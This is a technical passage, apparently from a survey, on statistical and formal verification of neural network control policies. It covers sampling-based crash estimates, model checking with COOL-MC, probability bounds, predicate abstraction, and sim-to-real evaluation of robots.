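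The reported averages include only networks that reached the goal at all. If three of five training runs produce networks that reach the goal with probability 0.8 and the other two produce networks that never reach it, the reported average is 0.8, but an engineer who trains one network can expect 0.48. For a fair comparison, the share of failed training runs should appear next to the average.

To test the regret estimate separately, the researchers built a map with a narrow alley where even a good driver often crashes. A variant of RARE without the estimate trained too much in the alley. With the estimate, RARE spent less time there, and RAREID achieved a clearly higher average return and goal probability. This supports the distinction between avoidable and unavoidable failures, although the researchers designed the map to bring out that difference.

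### An attempt with simulated robots

Racetrack has discrete states and actions. *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Scherer, 2025) adapts RARE to robots with continuous controls in the simulator Safety Gymnasium. It is a bachelor's thesis, so its results are preliminary, but they are useful because they include clear failures. Scherer combined RARE with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and trained five networks with each combination to drive a robot round a circle between walls.

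With a car-like robot and SAC, RARE raised the average probability of surviving an episode at both difficulty levels with walls. With the same robot and PPO, RARE made the averages at the easier of these levels slightly worse, but the standard deviation of the survival probability between trainings fell from 0.22 to 0.06. At the harder level with a simpler robot, RARE did worse with both algorithms. Policies trained with ordinary SAC survived almost every episode there, while both RARE variants had considerably lower survival probabilities.

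One possible reason is that the evaluations during training measured the return, not survival. RARE therefore directed the networks to places where they could collect more reward, which are not necessarily the most dangerous ones. Another possible reason is that Scherer sorted the archived states by their position on the map, as the original program does. States with the same position can differ greatly in speed and direction, so one may not represent the others well.

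### Weak spots and side effects of retraining

A region that is too large causes a similar problem in ordinary evaluation stages, because one representative stands for all its states. Suppose the policy fails from one of a region's ten cells. A randomly chosen representative misses the weak cell with probability 0.9, and the whole region then gets less training because it looks safe. If the program picks a new representative at each of ten stages, the probability of missing the weak cell every time falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Using smaller regions reveals more weak spots but requires more runs. An analyst can begin with large regions and divide those where different representatives give very different results.

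Retraining can also improve the policy in one region and worsen it in another. The network uses the same weights for all regions, so an update that helps the car leave a dead end can change how it takes a bend elsewhere. The constant ε_p reduces but does not remove this risk, and the drop on Barto-big between 70,000 and 90,000 episodes shows that ordinary training can have the same effect. The analyst should therefore save the old network and compare it with the new one cell by cell, for both crash and goal probabilities.

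Chance can make retraining look more successful than it was, because the cells with the lowest estimated goal probabilities tend to be underestimated. If all 600 cells of a map have a goal probability of 0.7 and the analyst estimates each from 738 runs, the 30 lowest will seem to improve by about 0.035 in the next batch even if retraining changed nothing. The analyst therefore has to run new simulations of both the old and new networks and compare their results.

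### A fresh sample for the final estimate

By the end of training, the analyst may have hundreds of estimates from the evaluation stages, but even the last ones may be unsuitable to report for the final network. If training continued after the last stage, they apply to an older network. Even if the weights have not changed, the estimates are biased when the analyst has used them to choose this network over others.

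Suppose 20 saved networks all have a true goal probability of 0.90, and the analyst estimates each from 738 runs and keeps the one with the highest estimate. That estimate will be about 0.92 on average. About half the time, at least one network will appear to meet a required goal probability of 0.92, although none does.

The remedy is to freeze the weights of the selected network and test it again with new random numbers. The analyst fixes the number of runs beforehand and reports the new estimate even if it is lower. The usual confidence calculation is then valid because the network was chosen without using these runs. If the environment generates its maps at random, the new runs also need maps that were not used in training or selection. Scherer, for example, chose networks by their training reward and then estimated their survival probabilities in separate runs.

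Testing the selected network on a fresh sample also takes far fewer runs than estimating every network precisely. Comparing 20 networks with 738 runs each and then testing the selected one with 18,445 runs takes 33,205 runs in total. The alternative is to estimate all 20 precisely enough that the guarantee holds for whichever one comes out best. By the Okamoto bound, with a tolerance of 0.01 and a joint error probability of 0.05, this takes 33,424 runs per network, or about 668,000 in total.

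The new sample makes the estimate for one network reliable, but reporting only the best of several training runs is still a problem. If the best of five networks has a goal probability of 0.76 in a fresh test, that figure is reliable for this network but a poor guide to what the next training run with the same method will produce. To predict that, the analyst needs the results of all five.

A fresh sample loses its value if the analyst keeps using it to make decisions. Suppose the analyst retrains and retests a network each time it fails the final test, until a version passes. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an inadequate network, the probability that at least one of ten such networks passes is about 0.40. An analyst who allows for up to ten attempts can give each one an error probability of 0.005, which keeps the total at or below 0.05. Each test then needs 29,958 runs instead of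 18,445, and every attempt needs new runs.

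## When exhaustive or symbolic verification can replace sampling

A calculation that covers every possible run has no sampling error, and an analyst can repeat it after each retraining without drawing new samples. Depending on the method, it gives the crash probability, an upper bound on that probability, or a proof that no crash is possible. All these methods need a formal model of the environment, and those that produce bounds or proofs also need the network's weights.

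### Why verifying single decisions is not enough

To verify a single decision of a network, the user specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and a tool searches the inputs for one that produces a forbidden output. In an example by Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead. The inputs are all sensor readings within a small error of the correct ones, and the forbidden output is driving forward.

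Some of these tools always find a proof or a counterexample eventually, but the time they take can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Faster tools calculate a range for each output that contains all its possible values. The range is often wider than necessary, so these tools may fail to prove a property that is true.

Such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no sample can, but it does not cover what happens after the decision. Suppose a car is at x = 0 with velocity 3, there is a wall at x = 4, and braking always lowers the velocity by 1. A tool has proved that the network never chooses an acceleration that hits a wall on the current move. The network may still keep the velocity at 3, because that takes the car only to x = 3. On the next move the car can slow only to 2, so it crashes whatever the network chooses. If it had braked at the start, it would have stopped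 in time.

Checking single decisions is enough to establish safety if the user can define a set of safe states and prove that no decision takes the car out of it. Control engineers describe such sets with *barrier functions*. Finding the set requires a model of how the car moves, and Marzari and colleagues point out that a learned barrier function must itself be verified. The approach also suits Racetrack poorly when there is noise, because every acceleration might fail. Almost any moving car could then hit a wall, so the set would contain hardly any moving states.

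### Building every state the policy can reach

The tool *COOL-MC*, which Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez presented in 2022, builds the induced Markov chain and passes it to the model checker Storm. It works as follows:

1. It queries the policy for an action in the start state.
2. It adds every state that this action can lead to, with the probabilities from the model.
3. It does the same for each new state until no new ones appear.
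4. Storm solves the resulting equations for the crash probability.

According to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), solving the chain leaves only a small numerical error. The solution also gives the probability for every other state, so one calculation can produce a heat map. On Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a frisbee, the chain had 14 states, and the agent controlled by the trained network fell into the water with probability 0.18.

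The chain can be much smaller than the full model because it leaves out actions the policy never takes and states it never reaches. In a taxi problem, the full model had 8,576 states and the chain had 252. In a task where an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the number of states fell only from 1.08 million to 1 million, but the number of transitions fell from 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full model but could solve the chain.

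The largest chain that COOL-MC could handle was for the same task on an 11 × 11 grid. It had 1,771,561 states, one for each way of placing the agent and two obstacles on 121 cells. Building it took 65 minutes, and Storm then took about 5 minutes to calculate the expected time until a collision. The 12 × 12 grid, with almost 3 million states, was too large. These experiments ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, so a machine with more memory would handle larger chains. But adding a third obstacle to the 11 × 11 grid would multiply the number of states by 121.

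COOL-MC took two to three milliseconds per state to build these chains. It queries the policy once per state, whereas sampling took about 461,000 queries for one start state in the earlier Racetrack example. If the policy can reach fewer states than that, enumerating them takes fewer queries and gives a more precise answer. A single car on a track with 550 open cells has at most the 66,550 configurations counted earlier, while a sampled heat map of the track takes about 250 million queries. Racetrack at this size is therefore a convenient test for sampling but does not require it. Sampling becomes necessary with much finer grids or with traffic.

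Precise values are also useful for comparing many versions of a policy. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) measures how much a patient's survival probability falls when the policy loses one of its inputs. Sampling error could hide a small fall. The sepsis model is small enough for PRISM or Storm to analyse without fixing a policy, so it does not test the limits of the method.

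COOL-MC can also calculate the effect of an imprecise sensor. If a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows every action the network would choose at any of those levels, and Storm finds the lowest and highest probability of running out of fuel. A sample would cover only one way of choosing among those actions.

The policy can be any network whose choice depends only on what it observes in the present state. It may see less than the full state, as in the 2026 bridge-maintenance study, also called *COOL-MC*. It may also choose at random, which *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) covers. If a network brakes with probability 0.9 and otherwise keeps its speed, the chain includes the outcomes of both choices, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies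 the method to language models. Query time matters more there, since building a chain as large as the one for the 11 × 11 grid would take 20 days at one second per answer.

### Bounding the probability from above

Enumeration does not work if positions and speeds are real numbers, because there are infinitely many states. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the states into regions and calculate an upper bound on the probability of a failure within k steps. Their policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. For each region the program does the following:

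1. An optimiser bounds the probability with which the network selects each action anywhere in the region.
2. If the bounds for some action are too far apart, the program splits the region and repeats the first step.
3. For each action, the program calculates a new region that contains every state the action can lead to.

After k rounds, the result is an *interval MDP*, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. A model checker then computes the failure probability, assuming the worst case within every range. The true failure probability from any start state in the region is at most this value.

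The true probability of failure can be much lower than the upper bound. Suppose a network brakes with a probability between 0.90 and 0.97, depending on where in the region the car is, and the car fails whenever it does not brake. Over seven steps, the upper bound is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52. If the car only visits states where the network brakes with probability 0.97, the true value is about 0.19.

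Bacci and Parker's results show the same effect. In one experiment, a network controls a car that must follow another for seven steps without hitting it. With coarse rectangular regions, the upper bound on the collision probability was 0.62 after 29 minutes of computation. With finer, eight-sided regions, it was 0.031 after 152 minutes. An analyst who needs a failure probability below 0.05 could approve the policy from the second bound, but the first would be no reason to reject it.

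The horizons were 20 steps for a bouncing ball, 7 for the following car and 6 for a pendulum, typically the longest that the program could handle within three hours. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. A Racetrack run of 20 to 30 moves would be too long for most of these horizons. Only the policy was random in these experiments. Bacci and Parker's earlier method, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), instead covers non-random policies whose actions can fail, as they do in Racetrack.

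Single-decision verification can supply the first step of such a calculation. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applies it to a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. A verification tool finds every manoeuvre that the network might advise in each cell of the state space. The calculation then assumes that the network advises the most dangerous one for that cell.

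Software for solving interval MDPs is now easier to find. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Storm's support for them. The main obstacle is still building the interval MDP, which took most of the running time of Bacci and Parker's program, while solving it took little.

### Proving that no crash is possible

If a requirement rules out crashes altogether, the analyst needs a proof that the policy never reaches a crash state. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) introduced *policy predicate abstraction* for this purpose in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. A *predicate* is a condition such as x ≤ 2, and states that agree on all the predicates form a group. The method connects one group to another if the network's chosen move in some state of the first can lead to a state in the second. If no sequence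 of connections leads from a group containing a start state to one containing a crash state, the policy is safe for any number of steps.

The program finds the connections with an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The constraints describe the network neuron by neuron. Each search involves one decision, so it needs only one copy of the network. *Bounded model checking*, an older method, describes a whole path at once and needs a copy for every step. On the benchmarks other than Racetrack, it got no further than seven steps in 12 hours.

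A small example shows how the proof works. A car starts at x = 0 or x = 1 with velocity 2, and there is a wall at x = 4. Each time it brakes, its velocity falls by 1 or 2 at random, but never below 0. The network brakes until the car stops.

Suppose the analyst begins with the predicates v ≤ 1 and x ≤ 2. The start states then belong to the group with v = 2 and x ≤ 2. This group also contains the state x = 2 with velocity 2, from which the car can move to x = 3 with velocity 1. The program therefore connects it to the group with v ≤ 1 and x ≥ 3, which includes the wall. This apparent route to a crash is false, because the car never reaches x = 2 with velocity 2. Adding the predicate x ≤ 1 separates that state from the start states, and only three groups remain reachable:

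| Group | After braking |
|---|---|
| v = 2, x ≤ 1 | v ≤ 1, x ≤ 2 |
| v ≤ 1, x ≤ 1 | v = 0, x unchanged |
| v ≤ 1, x = 2 | v = 0, x unchanged |

None of them includes the wall, so the crash probability is exactly 0. The proof would still hold if the model had the wrong probabilities for weak and strong braking.

An analyst who samples this car instead will see no crashes in 18,445 runs from x = 0. As calculated earlier, this shows with 95% confidence that the crash probability is at most about 1.6 in 10,000. More runs lower this bound but never bring it to 0, and the start at x = 1 needs its own sample.

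Now suppose braking fails completely with probability 0.001 and otherwise lowers the velocity by exactly 1. From x = 0 the car then crashes with probability 0.000002, mostly because braking fails at the first two attempts or at the first and third. A batch of 18,445 runs contains no crash with probability 0.96, so it usually looks the same as a batch from the safe car. Predicate abstraction distinguishes the two cars, but it only classifies this one as unsafe, as it would if the crash probability were 0.2. The analyst has to enumerate the states to find the probability.

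Standard Racetrack has the same problem, because a crash is always possible if every acceleration can fail, so Vinzent and colleagues removed the noise. Even then, predicate abstraction could not prove any start state safe until the predicates distinguished every state from every other. Enumeration checked each network in less than a second. On the other benchmarks (stacking blocks, sliding tiles and transporting packages), enumeration ran out of its 4 GB of memory. Predicate abstraction is thus most useful when there are too many states to list and failure is impossible.

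In 2022 the user still had to supply the predicates. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* criticised this requirement because it makes testing much more laborious. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated the step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their program starts without predicates, looks for a route to an unsafe state and checks whether the policy could take it. If not, the program adds predicates that rule the route out, as x ≤ 1 did in the example, and searches again.

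They tested the program on 27 combinations of a task and a network. It proved 14 policies safe, found a real failure in 6 and did not finish the other 7 within 12 hours. nuXmv, a general model checker, could not prove any of the policies safe, although it was sometimes much faster at finding failures. The hardest proof, for a puzzle with eight sliding tiles and a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, took 11.7 hours. Vinzent and colleagues put the current limit at around 80 predicates, with some exceptions. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) then worked on how to choose predicates that suit the particular policy.

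One weakness is that a run that stalls counts as safe, as it does with the failure state in DSMC.

### Choosing a method

If the environment exists only as a simulator, the analyst has to sample, for example with PyDSMC, which Gros and colleagues built for Gymnasium. Sampling is also the easiest option for policies with memory and for complicated continuous dynamics.

Enumeration is worth trying first when the formal model is finite. The speeds reported for COOL-MC would allow it to enumerate more than a million states in an hour. If enumeration runs out of memory, the analyst has lost an hour but can still sample from the same model.

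Sampling and upper bounds also work well together. Suppose sampling gives an estimated failure probability of 0.03 within seven steps, and the calculated upper bound for the same start state is 0.031. The results agree, and the true probability can be only slightly higher than the estimate. If the bound is 0.62 instead, the regions are probably too coarse, and smaller ones may lower it.

| Method | Guarantee | Requirements | Practical limit |
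|---|---|---|---|
| Single-decision verification | No input in a given set leads to a forbidden output | Network weights | Time can grow exponentially with network size; later steps not covered |
| Enumeration, as in *COOL-MC* | The probability, up to a small numerical error | Finite formal model; policy without memory | 1.77 million states with 8 GB of memory |
| Upper bounds, as in Bacci and Parker | Failure probability within k steps is no higher than the bound, for a whole region of start states | Equations for the environment; network weights; usually ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with 0 | 6 to 20 steps and up to 64 neurons per layer in three hours |
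| Policy predicate abstraction, as in Vinzent and colleagues | No unsafe state is reachable in any number of steps | Formal model with bounded integer variables; network weights; ReLU neurons | About 80 predicates; up to 64 neurons per layer in 12 hours |
| Statistical model checking | The probability, within a tolerance and with a stated confidence | Simulator | Very rare failures and very long runs |

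## What the guarantee covers and where it stops

A crash probability of 0.08 means little until the reader knows which network, environment and starting position it belongs to. A complete claim about a Racetrack network might read:

*The network with these weights, driving in this model of Barto-big with a noise of 0.2 and starting from this cell at velocity 0, crashes within 10,000 steps with an estimated probability of 0.08. The estimate comes from 18,445 independent runs, and the method is off by more than 0.01 with probability at most 0.05.*

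Let p(θ, M, s, φ) be the probability that a run meets the property φ when a network with weights θ acts in the model M from the start state s. The guarantee is then

P(|p̂ − p(θ, M, s, φ)| > ε) ≤ κ.

The tolerance ε and the error probability κ cover only the chance error in p̂, not a wrong choice of weights, model, start state or property.

A policy's weights are only part of the controller. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that changing the control rate or the history of observations changes the system under test. An estimate made before such a change no longer applies, even though the weights are the same.

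A wrongly coded property can be hard to notice. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a robot benchmark in which 5 of the 200 scenes count as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot has done anything meaningful, so a robot that never moves would score 2.5%. The same five scenes passed early in every evaluation, whichever network controlled the robot, so the fault lay in the benchmark. The paper excludes these scenes and requires someone to watch the recording of every claimed success.

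The runs must be independent. If a simulator does not repair a flat tyre when it resets, one puncture affects every later run, and the estimate p̂ varies more than the formula allows. Stopping sampling when the result looks good also breaks the guarantee, unless the method accounts for this.

### What the confidence refers to

A confidence of 95% describes how often the method works when the whole check is repeated many times. The true probability p is fixed, and only the estimate changes between repetitions.

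In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) used 100 runs with simulated robots to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability, allowing a 20% chance that the bound would be wrong. They repeated this 1,000 times with new runs. Some of the bounds were below the true probability, but no more than the permitted 20%.

The 95% is not the probability that a policy that passes is safe, because that probability also depends on how many of the tested policies are adequate. Suppose a laboratory submits 100 networks, of which 10 are adequate, and the test gives the wrong answer for 5% of each kind. On average, 9.5 adequate and 4.5 inadequate networks pass, so about 68% of those that pass are adequate. If only 1 of the 100 is adequate, this share falls to about 16% with the same test.

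A wrong bound doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. Suppose the limit on crash probability is 0.10. If the calculated upper bound is 0.07 and the true probability is 0.08, the bound is wrong but the policy still meets the requirement.

### When the model is wrong

For the braking car from the first section, let η be the probability that braking fails. Working backwards from the wall gives a crash probability of

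2η² − η⁴,

which is 0.0784 for η = 0.2 and 0.4375 for η = 0.5. If braking really fails half the time but the model has η = 0.2, the estimate will be too low by about 0.36. A million runs in this model would narrow the tolerance to about 0.0014, but still around 0.0784. None of these runs contains any information about the real road.

The analyst has to measure η, the probability that braking fails, on the real road. Suppose braking fails in 20 of 100 real attempts. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for η is then 0.127 to 0.292, so the crash probability could be anywhere from 0.032 to 0.163. Estimating the crash probability to within 0.01 takes about 3,600 real attempts, and simulating more runs does not reduce that number.

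Even an exact measurement of η would not reveal every error. The model assumes that attempts fail independently. Suppose instead that every attempt fails on the one trip in five when the road is icy, and every attempt works on the other trips, when it is dry. Braking still fails 20% of the time on the first attempt, but the car now crashes on 20% of its trips instead of 7.84%.

Vincent and colleagues state two conditions for their bounds: the simulator must match the real system exactly, including its random behaviour, and the runs must be independent and identically distributed. They also calculate the effect of a small mismatch, which matters when the sample is large. Suppose the real crash probability is 0.01 higher than the simulated one, and the analyst uses Okamoto's formula for a one-sided 95% upper bound. With 100 runs, the bound lies 0.122 above the estimate, and the limit on the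 probability that the bound is wrong rises only from 0.05 to 0.08. With 1,000 runs, that limit rises to 0.19. With 18,445 runs, the bound lies only 0.009 above the estimate, which is less than the mismatch, so the bound is more likely to be wrong than right.

They address this by adding an allowance α to the bound. If the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, the higher bound holds with the original confidence. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot by changing the spread of its starting states, with allowances of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The confidence held whenever the change in failure probability was within the allowance. But α has to come from outside the simulation, and they acknowledge that it may be hard to specify. For the braking car on the more slippery road, α would have to be 0.36.

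### Start states that the sample did not contain

Each value on a heat map applies to one start state. When positions are real numbers, any finite map leaves untested states between the tested ones.

An analyst can instead draw a new start state at random for each run. The result is an average over the chosen distribution, and it can hide a start from which the policy always crashes. If that start has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 18,445 runs misses it with probability 0.16. Even if the sample includes that start, it adds only 0.0001 to the average. The average is correct for the chosen distribution, but if the car begins one trip in five from that start in practice, its crash probability is at least 0.2.

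If the real start distribution or dynamics differ from those tested, the effect on the crash probability has an upper limit. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance is 0.05 between the tested and real start distributions, the crash probability can change by at most 0.05. Errors in the dynamics can add up over a run, so a distance of 0.01 between the next-state distributions at every step can change the crash probability over 25 steps by up to 0.25. Tangri and Calliess use a discounted version of this calculation to measure the gap between a simulator and the real environment.

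### Other drivers and imperfect sensors

Adding another driver to the Racetrack model requires a rule for what that driver does, and often nobody knows the probabilities.

Suppose a car driven by a trained network crashes with probability 0.30 if another driver cuts in and 0.01 otherwise. If the driver cuts in with probability q, the crash probability is 0.01 + 0.29q. A simulator in which the driver cuts in half the time gives 0.155, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.30. Traffic data can narrow the range for q, although people may drive differently near an automated car than the drivers in the data did.

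Alternatively, on a small model, a probabilistic model checker can compute the worst case by keeping the network fixed and choosing the other driver's actions to make a crash most likely. The resulting crash probability, 0.30 in this example, is an upper limit for every driver the model allows. Sampling can only test particular drivers, so it may miss a worse one.

Imperfect sensors are easier to include, because a simulator can add errors to the observations before the network receives them. Suppose the braking car's sensor misses the wall on the first move with probability 0.05, so the car starts braking one move late. The crash probability is then 0.95 × 0.0784 + 0.05 × 0.36, or about 0.092. A check that gives the network exact positions would report 0.078. Including sensor errors requires measuring how often they occur, and they may coincide with other dangers, as when fog hides the wall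 and makes the road wet.

If the network stores information from earlier observations, that memory is part of the start state. A car that has just lost sight of a cyclist can behave differently from one at the same position and speed that never detected the cyclist.

### Policies that keep learning

An estimate applies to fixed weights, so a policy that learns during use needs a new check after every update. Testing each new version on the road would expose people to a policy that may be unsafe. Tangri and Calliess avoid this with a method called Dejavu, which tests a new policy on runs that the current policy has already recorded:

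1. The current policy, already known to be safe, operates in the real environment while a candidate trains in a simulator.
2. The program freezes the candidate's weights.
3. It reweights the recorded runs to estimate the average cost the candidate would have had, where a cost could be a penalty for speeding.
4. It replaces the current policy only if an upper bound on this average is below the required limit.

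The weights for the third step come from importance sampling, as in the rare-event method described earlier. If the current policy brakes with probability 0.8 and the candidate with probability 0.9, a recorded run with two decisions to brake and one not to brake gets the weight (0.9/0.8)² × (0.1/0.2), or about 0.63, for costs after the third decision. The weighting works only if the current policy sometimes takes every action the candidate might take. A Racetrack network always picks the action with the highest Q-value, so its runs contain no information about a candidate that would choose differently.

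As with repeated tests after retraining, the tests have to share a total error probability, but here there is no limit on the number of tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the total, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on. These shares never add up to more than the total, however many tests follow. When a test approves its candidate, Dejavu saves data by passing that test's share on to later tests. It can do this because an error in the approving test would already mean that the candidate was unsafe or the bound was wrong.

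Tangri and Calliess tried the method on three simulated tasks, with 20 trainings for each and a total error probability of 0.1. Dejavu stayed within that error probability and collected more reward than the other safe methods. A method that learned directly in the target environment collected the most reward, but often used policies that exceeded the cost limit. In all three tasks the "real" environment was a second simulator, so nobody has shown that the method works on a physical machine. The method assumes that the environment and the distribution of start states stay the same, which is unlikely over years of operation.

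### One network and its training method

Even a precise estimate for one network is only one data point about the method that trained it, so a claim about the method needs results from many training runs.

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study in which language models help to generate robot policies, bases its success rates on ten independent rounds of generation and training per task. If all ten succeed, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0.72 to 1, and the exact Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.69 to 1. It takes 59 trainings without a failure to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of trainings succeed. Running each of the ten trained networks a million times would not reduce that number.

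A guarantee about a training method also does not establish that a particular network is adequate. If a method produces an adequate network in 95% of trainings, the network an engineer wants to use may be one of the other 5%. Tangri and Calliess make a similar objection to SPiDR, an earlier training method whose guarantee applies to the training procedure and an assumed range of environments, not to the individual policy in the actual environment.

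### Continuous systems in simulation

SMC needs only runs, so it also works for machines whose positions and speeds are real numbers. In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Zarei, Wang and Pajic used it on three machines controlled by neural networks and simulated in Simulink, an engineering program. They wrote the properties in signal temporal logic, which allows time limits in seconds. For example, ◇[0,10](x > 0.6) requires the position x to exceed 0.6 at some point in the first ten seconds.

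| Machine | Network | Property | Average number of runs per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | Hidden layers of 25 and 15 neurons | Reaches the hilltop within 4, 7 or 10 seconds | 2 to 160 |
| Two-legged robot | Two hidden layers of 400 neurons | Walks a given distance in 5 seconds without falling, tilting too far or drifting sideways | 7 to 160 |
| Magnet held in the air | Seven hidden layers of 5 neurons | Total position error stays below a limit for 5 seconds | 3 to 330 |

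According to Zarei and colleagues, the robot's network was too large for the exhaustive verification tools of the time. SMC took less than a second per test. Each test needed few runs because it only compared a probability with a threshold.

The actual error rates may exceed the stated 0.01 and 0.05 because the program recalculated the Clopper–Pearson significance level after each batch and stopped once it was low enough. Like the repeated checks described earlier, this can break the guarantee when the probability being checked is close to the threshold. In one experiment with the magnet, only 92 of 100 repetitions gave the same answer at a stated error probability of 0.05. If the true error rate were 0.05, chance alone would produce a result at least this poor about 13% of the time, so the experiment does not establish whether the rate was higher.

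The results are also averages over assumed conditions. The start states of the car and the robot came from normal distributions, as did the size of the steps in the magnet's reference signal. If the robot often starts in a posture that is rare under its assumed distribution, the tests provide little information about how it will walk.

### Robots tested on hardware

Testing the physical machine removes the simulator's errors but allows far fewer runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that evaluations of robot arms often have only 10 to 60 trials. *Physical AI* calculates that even 20 successes in 20 trials give a 95% lower bound of only 0.832 on the success rate. Distinguishing success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 takes about 356 trials per policy.

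Hardware trials may also depend on one another, because they share a set-up or an operator. If someone knocks a camera out of position in the morning, it affects every later trial that day. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that one team ran 50 hardware trials and 200 simulated ones for each task, policy and condition. The team did not tell the evaluators which policy was running, and it randomised the order of the trials, which prevents a gradual change in the equipment from favouring one policy. RoboArena, a comparison across seven institutions, included thousands of trials but reported neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

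Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, calculated lower bounds on performance from a few real trials alone. Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of real trials needed by adding simulations. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, repeat each real trial in a simulator and use the differences in score to correct the results of a larger set of simulations. Suppose 60 paired trials average 0.60 in reality and 0.70 in simulation, and the additional simulations average 0.72. The simplest version of the method subtracts the 0.10 difference between the paired averages, which gives an estimate of 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62.

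The tests used a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and had to pick up the other objects. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 additional simulations, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide instead of 0.187, and the method saved over 25% of the hardware trials. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72 for this policy. For another policy, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulations saved no hardware trials.

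The guarantee assumes that all objects, real and simulated, are independent draws from the distribution of objects the robot will meet. In the experiment, the 120 objects represented that distribution, and the additional simulated objects came from a different library. Badithela and colleagues removed simulated objects that had no counterpart in the real set, but the assumption still holds only approximately.

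Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, need no pairs. Their method uses the kind of imaginary bets that also produce confidence sequences, and a collection of simulators determines how much to bet. Only real outcomes change the gambler's wealth, so a bad simulator makes the interval wider but not invalid. They measured how accurately a humanoid robot followed commands and used recorded results from two other tests, one in which a pendulum struck a four-legged robot and one in which a mobile robot located a target. Across these and artificial examples, their intervals were on average about half as wide as those of the other valid methods. With 10 real trials or fewer, they were only about 10% narrower, so simulation cannot replace the first few dozen trials.

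A third approach allows for the gap when designing the controller. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) first showed why a fixed gap is not enough. They took a controller for a small wheeled robot, designed for a simulator without randomness, and ran it 1,000 times from the same start in a simulator with randomness. The robot collided 44 times. Their method bounds the difference between the next state predicted by a simple mathematical model and the simulator's average next state, for every state and action. They then design the controller to tolerate that difference. The guarantee covers behaviour in the simulator, which they assume is close to reality.

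These methods depend on different assumptions about the test conditions:

| Work | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zarei and colleagues | Simulated runs | The simulator is correct, and start states or reference signals follow the chosen distributions |
| Vincent and colleagues | Simulated runs | The simulator is exact, or the real failure probability is higher by at most α |
| Badithela and colleagues | Real trials with matching simulations, plus further simulations | All test situations come independently from the distribution met in use |
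| Chen and Weng | Real trials, with simulators only guiding the bets | Real trials are independent and conditions do not change |
| Sangeerth and colleagues | Comparison of a mathematical model with a simulator | The simulator is close to reality, and its next state varies within known limits |
| Tangri and Calliess | Recorded runs of the current policy | The environment and start distribution do not change, and runs are independent |

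None of these guarantees covers a robot that moves from the laboratory to a kitchen with different lighting and objects, unless the test situations included such kitchens.

### Stress tests, parameter ranges and monitoring

A *stress test*, such as running the Barto-big network with 50% noise, gives the crash probability under conditions the analyst has chosen, but not how often those conditions occur. If one trip in ten is on a slippery road with η = 0.5 throughout, and the other trips have η = 0.2, the braking car's overall crash probability is 0.9 × 0.0784 + 0.1 × 0.4375, or about 0.114. Using the average η of 0.23 for every trip would give only 0.103, because the crash probability is not linear in η.

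Testing a range of values helps when the analyst knows roughly how large η is. As η rises from 0.15 to 0.25, the braking car's crash probability rises from 0.044 to 0.121. Here the worst case is at the upper end, but a learned network may do worst somewhere in the middle, and sampling a few values could miss that point. An interval MDP covers the whole range and also allows η to change during a run. It does not cover the icy road where all attempts fail together, because the probability of failure there is 1, which is outside the range.

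Monitoring after deployment can detect errors that the analyst did not think of, including errors about how other drivers behave. Suppose the operator uses the sequential test from the section on sample sizes, with error probabilities of 0.05, to compare the predicted crash probability of 0.0784 with the alternative of 0.4375. If the alternative is true, the test takes about seven trips on average, and about three of them end in a crash.

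Monitoring the model's assumptions is safer than counting crashes. If the true value of η is 0.5, it takes only about a dozen braking attempts to distinguish it from 0.2, and the car can make these on an empty road with no wall nearby. The operator learns that the model is wrong before anyone crashes. However, this only works for assumptions the operator has thought to measure. Counting crashes doesn't depend on which assumptions the operator measures, but it is slow when crashes are rare.

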